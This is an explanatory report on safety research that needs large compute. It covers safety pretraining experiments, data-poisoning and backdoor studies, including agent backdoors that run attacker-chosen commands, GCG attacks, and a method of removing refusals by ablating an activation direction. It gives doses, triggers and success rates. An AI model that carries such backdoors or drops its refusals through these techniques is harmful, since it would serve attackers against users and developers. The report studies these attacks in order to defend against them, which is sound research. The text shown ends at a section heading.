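Maini and colleagues mixed in the safety text from the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, five members of the team later tested whether that was the best time. They used the same model size, 600 billion tokens and rewritten documents as before. One model saw the safety text from the start. Two others trained only on harmless documents for the first 20 and 60 per cent of the tokens respectively, and a fourth saw only harmless documents throughout. The team ran the experiment with and without the marker, which makes about seven models.

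When the models wrote in the ordinary way, those that started the safety text after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and the one trained only on harmless documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. With SafeBeam, the earliest start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. Starting early did not reduce general ability. Scores averaged 37.2 per cent with the earliest start and 36.1 per cent with harmless documents only.

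The team also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Under SafeBeam, the models that first saw safety text later in training resisted the attack much better than the one trained on it from the beginning. Without SafeBeam, the timing made no noticeable difference.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their design, which is that a model that starts the safety text earlier also sees more of it, so timing and amount change together. They answer that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters in its own right. That is reasonable, but a group with machine time could settle the question by giving every model the same number of safety tokens and changing only when they appear in training. It should also train each version more than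 once, because the reported error margins for the attack results come from generating the answers five times and do not show how much two identical training runs would differ.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Removing harmful documents from the training data made the Carnegie Mellon models less safe, but the filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues resisted long attempts to teach them the missing biology. To investigate the difference, O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered Carnegie Mellon model. These variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models, and a prompt containing several example answers could bypass their safeguards.

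They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, which would explain the difference. Precise facts about a virus come from a small part of the training text, so a model that never sees those documents cannot work the facts out. A tendency, such as willingness to help with a harmful request, does not depend on precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost any text. The hypothesis fits the results so far and also explains why the Carnegie Mellon team got further by adding text than by deleting it.

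O'Brien and colleagues also tried a gentler filter, in which a small classifier read the documents that contained suspect terms and put back the ones it judged harmless. This filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The model trained with the gentler filter throughout averaged 57.4 per cent on general tests, slightly above the unfiltered model's 56.1, and scored almost as low as the strictly filtered model on the dangerous subject.

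The team also tried teaching a model false biology, which brought no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. They had expected it to protect the model better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote thousands of scientific papers to include errors, and the team added these to the last stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the test.

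The original multiple-choice test contained many such clues. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which was almost a third of the test. A small difference between matched models means little if the test rewards this kind of guessing.

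A stronger attacker might overcome even the successful filter. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think attackers would find it harder to get good training data, since the harmless stand-in dataset they used cost its makers more than $200,000. If so, filtering makes misuse more expensive, by an amount that depends on what data an attacker could collect for free.

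### What models learn from text about AI

The web contains stories and warnings about AI that deceives people. A language model trained on them might learn that this is how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion of well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

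Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the training data cut the models' score from 45 to 9 per cent on tests of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The method is easy to adopt because developers don't need to filter the existing data or change the training algorithm. The models lost a little general ability, but Tice and colleagues expect that minor changes could prevent this.

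Researchers cannot use a finished model to find out whether its attitude came from what its training text says about AI, because mentions of AI run through the whole text and nobody can remove their influence afterwards. Fine-tuning an existing model on encouraging documents would show only whether it can learn a new attitude, not where it got the old one. However, the tests measure how a fairly weak model responds to prepared questions, and a capable system that acts on its own for hours might behave differently.

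### Who supplied the machines?

None of these four studies appears to have used Alps or a EuroHPC machine. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a commercial contract worth $476,000. They developed the filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and the attacks on the finished models ran on Isambard, a British supercomputer outside the EuroHPC network.

O'Brien and colleagues' published models come from four pretraining runs and eight versions of the short final stage, which would take about 68,000 GPU hours in total. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU hour, their contract would have bought about 160,000 hours. The published models may therefore account for less than half of the machine time, and trial runs and interruptions may have taken much of the rest.

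The main texts of the two Carnegie Mellon studies don't specify the machine used or the GPU hours. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens would take about 5,800 GPU hours at the speed of the Apertus run. An *Alignment Pretraining* run would take about 15,600 GPU hours if it were as long as those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models are the same size.

Europe's public computing grants could cover all of this. The seven models in the timing study would take about 41,000 GPU hours if each started from scratch. Several of them begin with the same harmless documents, so a team could train on those once and branch off from saved checkpoints, reducing the total to about 31,000 hours. That would just fit within a small Swiss project, with no hours left for failed runs. The full set of models published by O'Brien and colleagues would fit under the lower limit of EuroHPC's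 AI for Science route.

The gap exists partly because access to these computers depends on where researchers work. A group at Carnegie Mellon cannot lead a EuroHPC application and would need a Swiss partner to use Alps.

### Raising a model

One proposal to build safety into pretraining has received computing time on Alps. In their essay on "model raising", Aydin and colleagues argue that developers should rewrite the whole training text so that a model learns facts and values together. Models now learn from millions of authors and can imitate any of them. The rewritten text would instead present everything as the experience of a single narrator. For example, the model would read a diary entry in which the narrator opens *Moby Dick* and begins to read, rather than the bare text of the novel.

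The narrator would also take part in conversations, for example with a grandfather who explains forestry and why people should look after forests. The text would run from simple to complex, so that the model meets definitions of honesty before ethical dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Aydin and colleagues expect that having one narrator connect everything the model knows would make it harder to use that knowledge against the model's values, but they have not tested this.

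Nobody could rewrite trillions of words by hand, so an existing chatbot, called the teacher, would do it. The new model, called the student, would learn only from the teacher's text. The teacher's own safety training may be easy to break, but Aydin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter while the teacher works in a closed setting where nobody is trying to manipulate it. The student would then absorb the same values along with everything else, and they would be harder to undo than the teacher's.

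#### What could go wrong?

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Someone has to choose the values before training begins, and people have long struggled to write values down precisely. The team hopes the student can pick up values from the text, as children do from the people around them, without an explicit list. Companies may also prefer a neutral base model that they can adapt to many products, and a model with firm values might be less flexible. Aydin and colleagues accept that the method may not solve the problem alone and would be one layer of protection among others.

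They also raise the scale of the rewriting as a difficulty. As a rough estimate, a teacher needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two more for each token it writes, while training takes six for each token the student learns from. If the teacher and the student are the same size, rewriting the text takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the student. If the teacher is ten times as large, rewriting takes almost seven times as much. Several students could learn from the same rewritten text, which would spread the computation across them.

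A student model trained only on the teacher's text may also pick up the teacher's factual errors and blind spots. Researchers could measure this by training a matched student on the original text, which would require another training run.

The experiments at Carnegie Mellon partly support the proposal. Rewriting harmful documents helped, and moral education helped further. The timing study fits less well, because Aydin and colleagues want values in the text from the first token, whereas the models that were safest in ordinary use had first trained for a while on plain harmless documents. That result does agree with the proposal's idea of moving from simple to difficult material. The Carnegie Mellon models also trained mostly on ordinary web text, so neither study shows what would happen if a teacher rewrote all of it.

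#### The project on Alps

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects*, a list of projects that have received its computing grants, includes a student–teacher pretraining project called "From Training a Model to Raising a Model". Robert West of EPFL is the first of its seven academic leads. Three of the others, Aydin, Christian Cyron and Ashton Anderson, wrote the essay with him. The rest come from the Technical University of Munich, Stanford and Northeastern University.

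The list gives neither the number of GPU hours nor any results. A convincing test would need at least two students of the same size, one trained on the rewritten text and one on the original, that then go through the same post-training and fine-tuning attacks. A third student, trained on text that the teacher had rewritten without the values, would make the test better still, because rewriting can also improve a model simply by making its text cleaner.

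### Do the results hold for larger models?

All the results so far come from models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on far less text than commercial models. There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to commercial models.

A filter that works on a small collection may let too many dangerous documents through on a large one. On a test set, the list of suspect terms caught 98 per cent of the documents O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove. Apertus was trained on 27 times as much text as each of their models. If dangerous documents were equally common in both collections, the 2 per cent the filter missed would be 27 times as many documents, and a larger model would also learn more from each. Larger models are also better at combining scattered hints and at using what they find through a search tool, which filtering doesn't prevent.

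The evidence on filtering is nevertheless encouraging. Rathi and Radford's filtering protected larger models better than smaller ones, as did Glarou and Jaggi's combined method. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size and left the effect of model size to future work.

There is much less evidence on how model size affects tendencies, because the two Carnegie Mellon studies each used a single size. Larger models might learn the lesson of a moral education article more thoroughly, or they might only learn to imitate that kind of text when the context calls for it. Nobody can tell which from a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

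#### Passing safety from a small model to a larger one

To try to get around this problem, Shang and colleagues used the small SafeLM as a teacher for larger models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. The larger model, the student, writes an answer to a prompt from the safety text. At each position in the answer, SafeLM gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the student writes the answers, training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. The student also trains on ordinary example conversations to keep its general ability.

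The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on mathematics, averaged over four tests.

| Student | Ordinary safety post-training | Learning from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.7 | 11.9 |

Learning from SafeLM helped all three students, but the benefit shrank from almost two-thirds in the smallest to less than a third in the largest. Size may not be the reason, because the Llama models come from a different family and split words into tokens differently. The training therefore had to match two vocabularies before comparing probabilities. A larger safety-pretrained teacher from the same family as the students would help separate the two explanations, but Shang and colleagues had only one suitable teacher.

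The protection also failed under a deliberate attack. When harmful examples replaced 10 per cent of the mathematics data, 51 per cent of harmful requests succeeded on the smallest student, compared with 57 per cent with ordinary safety training. At 20 per cent or more, the two did equally badly. SafeLM itself was far more resistant, with 23 per cent of harmful requests succeeding at that level. Much of the protection SafeLM gained from pretraining did not pass to the student.

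These results show that a larger model can get some of the benefit of safety pretraining from a smaller one. They do not show that safety pretraining itself works at 8 billion parameters, because nobody pretrained a model of that size with safety text.

#### What a public allocation could test

Training models of several sizes would be more useful than training one large model. Matched pairs of models with 1, 3, 8 and 20 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens each, would take about 200,000 GPU hours, which is within EuroHPC's range for AI for Science. If the benefit of the safety text grew or stayed level over this twentyfold increase in size, researchers would have much better reason to expect it to hold in larger models.

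For models of 70 billion parameters, a team could continue training from an Apertus checkpoint. A large Swiss project of 500,000 GPU hours would be enough to train two branches on about 600 billion tokens each, one with safety text and one without. This would test whether safety text added late in pretraining still helps a large model. It couldn't test filtering, because both branches would already have been trained on trillions of tokens of unfiltered text.

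### Is research on finished models enough?

Many safety researchers never pretrain a model, and some of the results above support that choice. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, did better than data filtering on the multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Unlike data filtering, it also stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. Companies that keep their weights secret can filter the model's inputs and outputs too, so they have less reason to worry about a safeguard that fine-tuning can undo.

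Some groups can study safety pretraining without doing it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues published 18 models, including checkpoints from before the final stage of training, and SafeLM is also free to download. Shang and colleagues used only models that others had published, including one of the filtered biology models as a teacher for Zephyr, an ordinary model of about the same size. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Zephyr's score on the biology test rose by less than one percentage point, compared with eight points when the researchers had suppressed the biology knowledge with a standard post-training method.

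That success depended on someone having already pretrained the teacher for safety. When Shang and colleagues replaced SafeLM with a teacher that had only ordinary safety post-training, the student did slightly worse after the mathematics training than it had with no teacher, with 15.8 per cent of harmful requests succeeding, against 14.2 per cent.

Post-training and pretraining research also work better together. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on filtered data resisted the widest range of attacks when circuit breaking was added. A researcher who studied only finished models could have measured how circuit breaking fails, but not whether it fails because the model still has the knowledge.

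A European group with a small allocation could therefore begin with the published models and save its GPU hours for a question that remains open. One obvious candidate is whether filtering still works when a model is trained on several languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained on English web text and compiled their list of suspect terms from English papers. If a model is also trained on Polish or German text about viruses, the English list will miss much of it, and the model may be able to answer in English what it learned in another language. Testing this would require matched models trained on several languages, with the filter applied to one language or to all of them.

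## Which attacks can academics test at large scale?

Safety researchers attack AI models to find weaknesses before people with bad intentions do. Some attacks need only a prompt, and a university can try thousands of them with little computing power. Others happen during training, so researchers can study them only by training models. The main example is data poisoning, and the training data for Apertus includes harmless text planted to help researchers study it. A European public grant is large enough to repeat the biggest poisoning study published by late 2025, but training a commercial frontier model takes thousands of times as much computing power as training the largest model in that study.

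### What attack studies use up

The studies that need the least computing power send queries to a finished model, either a downloaded one or a company's product. Most of the computation comes from repeating queries. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts, or some 32,000 answers for a single measurement.

Other studies use GPU time on downloaded weights, for example to fine-tune a model until it stops refusing. Researchers can also poison the post-training data of a model that someone else pretrained. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers four such models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach refusal made over 90 per cent of the attacks succeed.

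Attacks on pretraining require a new model for each variation.

| What the study uses | What it can test | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | Whether users can get past the safeguards | Little per answer, but often tens of thousands of answers |
| GPU time on downloaded weights | Whether someone with access to the weights or the post-training data can undo the safeguards | Up to 48 GPU hours for one fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues |
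| Whole pretraining runs | Whether planted text can corrupt a model, and how much text it takes | About 40 GPU hours for a model of 600 million parameters, 19,000 for one of 13 billion |

The figures in the last row are estimates based on the speed of the Apertus run on Alps. A very small pretraining run takes no more compute than a fine-tuning attack, so even a modest allocation is enough to start studying pretraining.

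### Poisoning a fixed share of the text

Pretraining is an attractive target because developers copy much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Many attacks aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. People who download a finished model don't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger is. Researchers have to control the training data to measure how much planted text an attack needs.

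In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They tested four attacks. In three, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its own prompt (which may contain private instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model for every user, for example towards one brand of printer. In the main experiments, the team poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. They then gave the models ordinary post-training with clean data.

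Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Some of the poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, yet behaved normally without it. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, as the trigger made the answers incoherent but no less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such complex behaviour. The largest averaged 51 per cent on eight general tests, compared with 63 per cent for a model of the same design trained on about twenty times as much text.

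The team also cut the amount of poison in the gibberish attack tenfold at a time. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or one token in every 100,000.

This design could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training text or a fixed amount. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent always meant 100 million. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so the attack becomes harder as models grow if it requires a fixed percentage, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

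### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, regardless of the model's size.

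They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model. This made 24 combinations, and the team trained each one three times from different random starting points, for 72 models.

All the models had the gibberish backdoor, because researchers can test for it without post-training the model first. Gibberish has very high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The team therefore compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

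The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed at every size with 100. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. These documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The 2024 results fit this pattern. A dose of 0.001 per cent of the text, or a million tokens, was enough, but the next dose down, 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. The agreement is only rough because the two studies planted different documents.

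Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They did this by continuing to train Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published checkpoints. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and hardly at all on how far its training had already progressed. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

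### What the runs cost

At 20 tokens per parameter, the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens becomes

C = 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

so a model twice as large costs four times as much to train. For 13 billion parameters, this gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 19,000 GPU hours at the speed of the Apertus run.

A small Swiss project of 32,000 GPU hours therefore covers one such model. A single model is more useful in backdoor research than in research on filtering, because researchers can compare its behaviour with and without the trigger. But it shows only whether one dose worked in one training run, and the full experiment needs far more GPU hours.

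| Parameters | Models | GPU hours per model | GPU hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 27 | 21 to 82 | 1,300 |
| 2 billion | 27 | 230 to 910 | 14,400 |
| 7 billion | 9 | 5,600 | 50,400 |
| 13 billion | 9 | 19,300 | 174,000 |
| All | 72 | | 240,000 |

The total is about half the size of a large Swiss project and fits within the range of EuroHPC's AI for Science route. The nine largest models account for almost three-quarters of it.

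Planting three backdoors in each model, with a different trigger for each dose, would reduce the 72 runs to 24 and the computing time to about 80,000 GPU hours. The Apertus team planted several kinds of poison in one run. Learning one trigger might make the next easier to learn, so researchers would first have to check on small models that the backdoors do not affect one another.

Continuing from a published checkpoint takes even less compute. The Pythia experiments trained on poisoned text for up to 300 steps, which would take about 25 GPU hours on Alps. Another 1,700 steps on clean text, to see whether the backdoor fades, would take about 140 GPU hours, while pretraining the same model from the start would take nearly 12,000.

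The 2024 study was also small enough for a public grant, since its 35 poisoned models would take about 58,000 GPU hours on Alps. Zhang and colleagues give a total of about 175 zettaFLOP (1.75 × 10²³ FLOP), nearly three times what the formula predicts. They also report that their GPUs ran at about 35 per cent of full speed, so the total is probably what the chips could have done at full speed in that time, not what they did.

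### Who supplied the machines?

Companies appear to have supplied the computers for both sets of pretraining runs, although ETH Zurich had researchers on both teams. Zhang and colleagues came from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, and ran everything on "an industry cluster". They could hardly have used Alps, which ETH Zurich inaugurated only a month before the study appeared.

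The 2025 study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Javier Rando, affiliated with both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72 pretraining runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. The team does not say which machine it used, but Anthropic is the most likely supplier of the computing power.

The team ran its smaller, cheaper experiments, which trained and tested the Pythia models, on Baskerville, a publicly funded machine at the University of Birmingham. It also thanked the operators of Isambard-AI, a public computer in Bristol. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute designed and ran most of these experiments. The institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

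Anthropic explains that earlier poisoning studies tended to be small because pretraining takes a lot of computing power. The calculations above suggest that European academics could now run large ones without a company. They would have to decide in advance what to withhold, as with any deliberately flawed model. Souly and colleagues held back code and data that might help attackers.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

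The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed constant at 250 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but only for the gibberish attack, which is among the easiest to plant. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a frontier model.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen et al. fine-tuned 24 pretrained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data. The larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly, although Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. Such experiments are a good use of GPU time for a group that cannot pretrain, because fine-tuning lets it study much larger models. But fine-tuning is a poor substitute for pretraining, in which a model sees the planted text among billions or trillions of other tokens.

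#### Backdoors in agents

In 2026, Hu and colleagues, most of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme or on its staff, studied a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger made the agent run a command that the attacker had chosen.

With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived three stages of post-training on clean data. Each prompt was tried 32 times. When the trigger was text that could occur in a user's ordinary requests, the attack succeeded at least once on 13 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 per cent for the middle one and 93 per cent for the largest. The 93 per cent figure implies a success rate of at least 8 per cent per attempt. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded at least once on 2, 4 and 10.5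 per cent of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and their general ability did not suffer, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

Results also depended heavily on how the team wrote the planted text. With the same trigger in the largest model, one style of text succeeded on 93 per cent of prompts and another on 3 per cent. A single failed attempt to poison a model is therefore weak evidence that a better-designed one would also fail.

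Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The experiment shows that a larger model learns more from the same poison. Larger models normally get more clean text, however, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text along with model size, but for a much simpler behaviour.

The agent attack also needed far more planted text. In the largest model with the rare trigger, it succeeded on 20 per cent of prompts at the original dose and on 0.8 per cent at a tenth of that dose. At the lowest dose, which was twenty times smaller again but still 2,500 documents, the rate rose to 1.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to chance, since they had the resources for only one run at each of the lower doses.

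An academic group could fill this gap. One such run would take about 2,300 GPU hours on Alps. Nine runs, three at each of three low doses, would take about 21,000 GPU hours and leave a third of a small Swiss grant for post-training and tests.

#### How much further could a public grant go?

A large Swiss project of 500,000 GPU hours would not extend the 2025 series very far, because the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size. It could cover nine runs at a single new size, as in the original design, for a model of up to about 22 billion parameters, or three runs at a single dose for one of up to about 38 billion.

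To test a much larger model, a team could start from a checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus and train it on another 10 billion tokens, which would take about 4,000 GPU hours. If the team scattered 250 poisoned documents through that text, the share of poisoned documents would be about the same as for the smallest model in the 2025 study. The experiment would show whether a large model picks up a backdoor from so few documents, but not whether the backdoor survives trillions of tokens of clean text afterwards.

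Apertus already contains one such test, because its developers planted harmless backdoors in the training run for researchers to study, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. But the trigger meant to make the model switch to German appears in only a hundred conversations, and in the 2025 study, a hundred documents were too few even to make a model produce gibberish. If the trigger does nothing, that would not be evidence that a model of this size is hard to poison.

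### What stays out of reach

Academics cannot repeat these experiments at frontier scale. Training Grok 4 took roughly 25,000 times as much computing power as training the largest model in the 2025 study. Outsiders can only ask a company to plant a harmless backdoor in a run of that size, though this would cost the company almost nothing extra.

Post-training is also difficult to study from outside, because the outcome depends on methods that companies keep secret. The gibberish backdoor survived the post-training that Zhang and colleagues used, and the agent backdoor survived a longer sequence that included reinforcement learning. The German backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia after Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples. But those examples taught it to answer German questions in English, which directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't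 know what an attacker has planted cannot do that. Some companies also train the model on more high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. According to Hu and colleagues, nobody knows how that affects a backdoor.

Academics can reproduce published training recipes, such as those for OLMo and Apertus, and test which steps remove a backdoor. The results would help any developer who uses similar steps, but they wouldn't show whether a particular commercial model is safe.

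Tests on deployed systems are harder still, because a university cannot responsibly plant harmful text on the web and wait for a company to train on it. Researchers can study separately whether such text would get into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives web crawling and later cleaning, and identifies public discussion pages as a possible route into training data. The estimate concerns the collection of text, and a company may filter its own collection differently.

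Even access to the training text would not reveal every backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models that gave secret answers to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. The team, from Meta and French universities, wanted to help dataset owners detect whether a developer had used their text.

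Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before the system runs them, because this works whatever the trigger is. Academics can build and attack such checks around their own models. Only a company, or testers it lets in, can measure how well the company's own checks would stop a poisoned agent.

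## When are open-weight models enough?

Most safety experiments don't require pretraining a model. Researchers who want to know how a model's safeguards fail, or whether a new defence works, need the finished weights and enough GPUs to run and fine-tune the model. Companies now publish the weights of models far stronger than any university could train. But researchers need a public supercomputer for the largest ones, and the companies disclose little about how the models came to behave as they do.

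### What researchers can do with the weights

Refusals are a good example. Researchers can run a few hundred harmful prompts and a few hundred harmless ones, record the list of activations at one layer of the network each time, average the lists for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction r that roughly separates prompts the model refuses from those it answers. To remove this direction from an activation h, they calculate

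h′ = h − (h · r) r

where h · r measures how far h points along r. Many open models largely stop refusing when researchers alter their activations in this way, although nobody has retrained them. On a model of modest size, the experiment takes one or two GPUs and no training data. It can also be the start of a defence study, in which researchers try to make refusals depend on more than one direction and then repeat the attack. None of this works through a commercial API, because customers never see the activations.

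Downloaded weights also stay the same, so two groups that download the same file test the same model, and a third can repeat their work years later.

European researchers already use published models for work that would otherwise cost far more, as Souly and colleagues did in their poisoning experiments on Pythia and Llama. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes a German group that studies autonomous agents, AI testing, and how models generalise from their training data. The group could do most of its work on agents and testing with finished models, but generalisation is harder to study without the training data.

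Open-weight models also deserve study because many people use them and their makers cannot recall downloaded copies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

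University groups could not easily build such models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 94 per cent on the hardest version of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, according to its maker. The larger of the two Apertus models scored about 31 per cent on GPQA in 2025. More GPU hours alone would not close the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the same company, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly less than Apertus.

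### How far behind closed models are they?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

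*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, based on an index designed to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from the United States, was 177 days behind.

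The gap is wider for hacking, which matters more to safety researchers than general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the model four months behind closed models on short tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

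| Measured by | What it compared | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

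The figures for general ability may be too low, because developers know the public tests and can train for them, deliberately or not. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, four months would be closer to eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside providers, whose copies may perform worse than the original.

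A lag in days also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The same two models scored 47 and 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Three months earlier, the best open model had trailed by only three points on that index. Some of the change may come from the index itself, which Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

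How much the lag of open-weight models matters depends on the experiment. Someone studying why fine-tuning removes refusals can use a model from last year, provided newer ones have the same weakness. Someone measuring how much an AI system can help a hacker will underestimate the most capable systems, because open-weight models are half a year or more behind them. The measurement would still be useful, because it describes what anyone can download and run without supervision.

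### Does it matter that many of the models are Chinese?

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, points out that the figures cover only requests made through OpenRouter.

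A model's country of origin hardly matters for research on how safeguards fail. Researchers can run an open-weight model on a European machine without sending anything to its maker, and they can apply the same attack to several families of models to see whether the result holds.

A model's origin matters more when researchers study what the model says, such as whether it is politically neutral. A developer's choices shape how a model answers sensitive questions, so tests on Alibaba's Qwen mainly show the effects of Alibaba's choices. CSCS advises people who use its copies of open models to check the results, because most of them come from other developers and are "aligned with their creators' principles".

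Researchers may also not know which model's behaviour they are studying. Tom's Hardware reports that many observers believe Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models, although several of the companies deny it. If the observers are right, an odd behaviour in an open model may have come from a closed one, and nobody outside the company can check.

Research groups also depend on a supply of open-weight models that politics could interrupt. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, a forecast that assumes American companies can stop others from training on their models' output. According to Mozilla, Washington has debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

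A group that wants to avoid this dependence could use Amazon's Ergo, though it was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other options are Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in autumn 2026, and Google's smaller Gemma models.

### What the makers keep back

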